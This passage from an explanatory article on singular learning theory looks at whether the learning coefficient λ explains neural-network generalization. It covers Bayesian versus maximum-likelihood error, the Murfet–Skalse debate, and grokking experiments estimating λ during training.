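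If training instead finds the best fit to the training data, a singularity can increase the generalization error. An example is the linear network with 10 inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs, whose weights are an incoming vector a and an outgoing vector b. If the true map is zero, the error is proportional to |a|²|b|², so λ is the smaller of 10/2 and 2/2, which is 1. The Bayes row in the table assumes a smooth prior on the weights.

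| Prediction | Error × n, true map of rank 1 | Error × n, true map zero |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 5.5 | 1 |
| Maximum likelihood | 5.5 | 6.95 |

Moving the truth to the singular point lowers the Bayes error by 82% but raises the maximum likelihood error by 26%. So the theorem that degeneracy lowers the Bayes error does not apply to a single fit such as maximum likelihood.

Murfet and colleagues presented this contrast as a reason to prefer Bayesian prediction in deep learning. They compared it theoretically with maximum likelihood and with maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, which picks the parameter with the highest posterior density. Their experiments included MAP but not maximum likelihood.

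The networks were the small ones also used to test the Laplace approximation. Gradient descent gave the MAP estimate, and posterior samples then replaced the estimated parameters in the last layer or the last two layers. The table gives the slope of the average generalization error against 1/n, which estimates n times the error.

| Early hidden layers | Activation in the last block | MAP | Last layer sampled | Last two layers sampled |
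|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 10.7 | 6.4 | 9.7 |
| 5 | none | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| 1 | ReLU | 5.3 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 5 | ReLU | 1.98 | 1.47 | 0.84 |

Sampling lowered the error in every row, by 9% to 58%. But in the first row, sampling two layers did much worse than sampling one, although it should come closer to full Bayesian prediction. Murfet and colleagues suspect that the sampler has more trouble with the singular posterior over two layers. They add in the 2022 version that sampling's advantage over MAP was larger when they trained with small batches, and that their conclusion also held when the model did not contain the true distribution.

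These experiments support averaging over the posterior, but they don't explain why the single networks that people use generalize, since the MAP networks in the table did worse.

### Whether n is large enough

Skalse objects that singular learning theory mostly describes the limit of infinite data, where classical learning theory already explains generalization. The classical explanation uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points to which a model can assign every combination of two labels. If there are far more training examples than this, any classifier with a low training error probably has a low test error too.

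One commenter points out that the classical result's bounds are far looser than the errors people observe. Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam adds that λ/n describes the average case, whereas the VC dimension describes the worst case. Skalse's main concern is generalization from little data, which Skalse agrees the classical theory does not explain either.

Murfet considers it an empirical question whether the large-n formulas work at realistic sample sizes. As encouraging evidence, Murfet cites a 2023 study in which the free energy formula worked surprisingly well at fairly low n. The study used a toy model of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has hidden units.

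Vaintrob also thought in 2023 that n was large enough in realistic networks for approximate singularities to be visible, but later argued that it was not. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* gives two examples. In the first, mean-field theory, a different approximation, predicts the Bayesian behaviour of a network that learns modular addition. Each hidden unit's incoming weights act like a random draw from a fixed distribution, so the leading term of the free energy is proportional to the number of units. The coefficient is a numerical integral, whereas λ is always a rational number. This prediction holds until n is exponentially large in the number of units.

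The second example approximates a weight matrix by a product of two thinner matrices. The singular theory applies only if some of the matrix's singular values are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. But in trained networks they fall off gradually, with the i-th roughly proportional to 1/i^0.3 or 1/i^0.5. According to the post, treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy. The post leaves out the calculation, so this example is harder to assess.

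The post argues that experiments done under the name of singular learning theory measure quantities such as free energy and heat capacity, which exist whether or not a singularity controls them. An estimate of λ can therefore be informative about a network even if Watanabe's expansion does not describe it.

### Whether a low λ means good predictions

Skalse's main criticism is that nothing in the theory connects a low λ with the functions that are likely to be true in practice. The example is a polynomial model with 15 parameters:

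f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Suppose the only observation is f(1) = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it, and most people would guess the constant function. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because more parameters can vary freely when the long products are zero, and that the model is therefore biased toward complicated functions.

The conclusion is right, but the calculation is wrong. If the inputs vary, each of the five coefficients adds ½ to λ, whether or not its true value is zero, so λ is 5/2 for all five functions. They differ in the multiplicity m, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant function. A higher multiplicity also increases the posterior weight, but only by a power of log n. With a single observation, the prior matters more than either λ or m. If every parameter is uniform between −1 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.58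 for the coefficient of x⁴ and 0.064 for the constant term.

In a simpler model, θ₁x + θ₂³, the simpler function does have the higher λ, as Skalse wants. Here λ is 1 if the true function is the constant 1 and 2/3 if it is x. Murfet was unsure which function had the lower λ in Skalse's model, but agreed that one can build models where the simpler function has the higher λ. Murfet saw no contradiction in this, because λ measures complexity only relative to a model, as in the lookup-table example.

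Murfet then separated two questions. The first is how models with very many parameters can generalize at all, when criteria such as BIC suggest they should not. Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering this, apart from gaps such as the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize well on real data. Murfet said the theory is far from answering this, and that some introductory posts had let readers believe otherwise. Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism.

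Other defenders argued that the polynomial is atypical. Jesse Hoogland pointed out that a network's parameters have more freedom to vary when the function it computes is simple. If two neighbouring straight pieces of a ReLU network's function line up, the kink between them disappears, and the parameters that set its location can vary without changing the function. Hoogland took the polynomial's symmetries, by contrast, to be the same everywhere. But the polynomial also gains freedom only at particular functions, those with zero coefficients. Skalse agreed that a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but maintained that the theorems do not imply this and that it is an additional assumption about networks.

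The known learning coefficients support part of that assumption. For tanh and linear networks, λ is lower when a smaller network could represent the truth. One commenter offered this as an explanation of generalization. Skalse replied that it explains good predictions only if small networks describe the real world well, and that this was what needed explaining.

Skalse's own explanation is that most of a network's parameter space represents simple functions, and that training finds a given function about as often as randomly sampling the parameters would. Another commenter objected that this is too general, because any model with a short description, including polynomials that generalize badly, must give little of its parameter space to very complex functions.

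Critics can also object that λ depends on the true distribution, so one cannot calculate it from the model and the training method alone. Defenders see this as a strength, because the same network can generalize when trained on real labels but not when trained on random ones. Its VC dimension is the same in both cases, so measures like VC dimension cannot explain the difference. However, analysts can only estimate λ from data, with all the sampling problems described in the previous section.

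### Grokking experiments

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, predicts new data badly for a long time, and then improves abruptly. Grokking is a natural test case because the same network reaches a memorizing solution and later a generalizing one, with similar training losses.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) argue that the network moves from a solution with a higher λ to one with a lower λ. They trained networks with one hidden layer of squaring units to add two numbers modulo a prime p. In the main experiment, they set p to 53, used 1,024 hidden units, and trained on 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs. They repeated the training with 100 random seeds.

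They also derived formulas for λ. For a typical generalizing solution with K hidden units, λ is K(3p − 1)/2, which is 80,896 here. For the memorizing solution, λ lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, or between about 2,783 and 27,136. The generalizing solution therefore has the larger λ, contrary to the argument, but the two results are not comparable because the formula for memorization holds the hidden layer fixed and counts only the output weights.

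The value for the generalizing solution is over 99% of half the parameter count, since the formula subtracts only the rescaling of each unit. The formula can't be exact for this task, because it assumes that the data determine 161,792 directions in parameter space, but 2,809 possible inputs with 53 outputs each give only 148,877 numbers. Cullen and colleagues describe the formula as a reference value and note that solutions which effectively use fewer units would have a lower λ. A solution would have to use at most 343 of the 1,024 units for its λ to fall below even the upper limit for memorization.

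The case for a falling λ therefore depends on the estimates made during training. The estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell while validation accuracy improved sharply and training accuracy hardly changed. The estimate used only training data, so it carried some information about the transition. But the average curvature of the loss followed nearly the same path until the end of the transition. After that, curvature rose while the estimate of λ kept falling.

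This similarity is unsurprising given the sampler's settings. Cullen and colleagues multiplied the average training loss by 30 and used a pull of strength γ = 5 toward the trained weights. With these settings, the quadratic calculation in the previous section implies that a direction needs a curvature of at least 1/6 to contribute even half of its full share. The estimates therefore depend on curvature as well as on λ. Cullen and colleagues rely only on comparisons made with the same settings.

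They also found that the final estimate of λ grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, although networks of every width eventually generalized. Both their formula and the mean-field account of modular addition predict this growth, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The results do show that a higher λ need not mean worse predictions when the networks differ in size.

In the experiments from December 2025, Lakkapragada tested whether the change in free energy predicts how long grokking takes. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Among these, the logarithm of the time to grok fell as the change in free energy increased, as predicted, but the fit was poor. In a second test, on 60 toy models of superposition, the sign of the slope depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions. Lakkapragada called that test inconclusive.

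The hypothesis comes from the Arrhenius law in chemistry, where the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier between two states. Lakkapragada measured the difference between the states, not the barrier, and lists estimating the barrier as future work. Because the analysis left out the 332 networks that did not grok, it cannot show whether λ predicts which networks will generalize.

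Neither study reports a correlation between λ and test error across many networks with the same architecture and training loss. Such a correlation would help predict test error, but it could arise without λ affecting test error. In Cullen and colleagues' experiments, for example, higher learning rates were associated with both a lower peak in the estimated λ and a shorter delay before generalization, but the learning rate may have affected the two separately.

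A correlation found in one kind of network may also fail in another. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) compares the generalization gap with an estimate based on the Takeuchi criterion. For four small architectures trained on a reduced set of handwritten digits, the rank correlation ranged from −0.63 to 0.28, although a valid estimate of the gap should correlate positively. Lakkapragada gives a similar warning about λ in a footnote. On a sine-wave regression task, a wide ReLU network that memorized the data had a lower estimated λ than a linear model that generalized.

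A convincing test would hold the architecture and training loss fixed and check whether λ predicts test error better than curvature or the size of the weights does. Even a strong result would not show that λ directly causes a network's error, since weight settings with different λ can compute the same function. λ could affect error only by influencing which functions training reaches.
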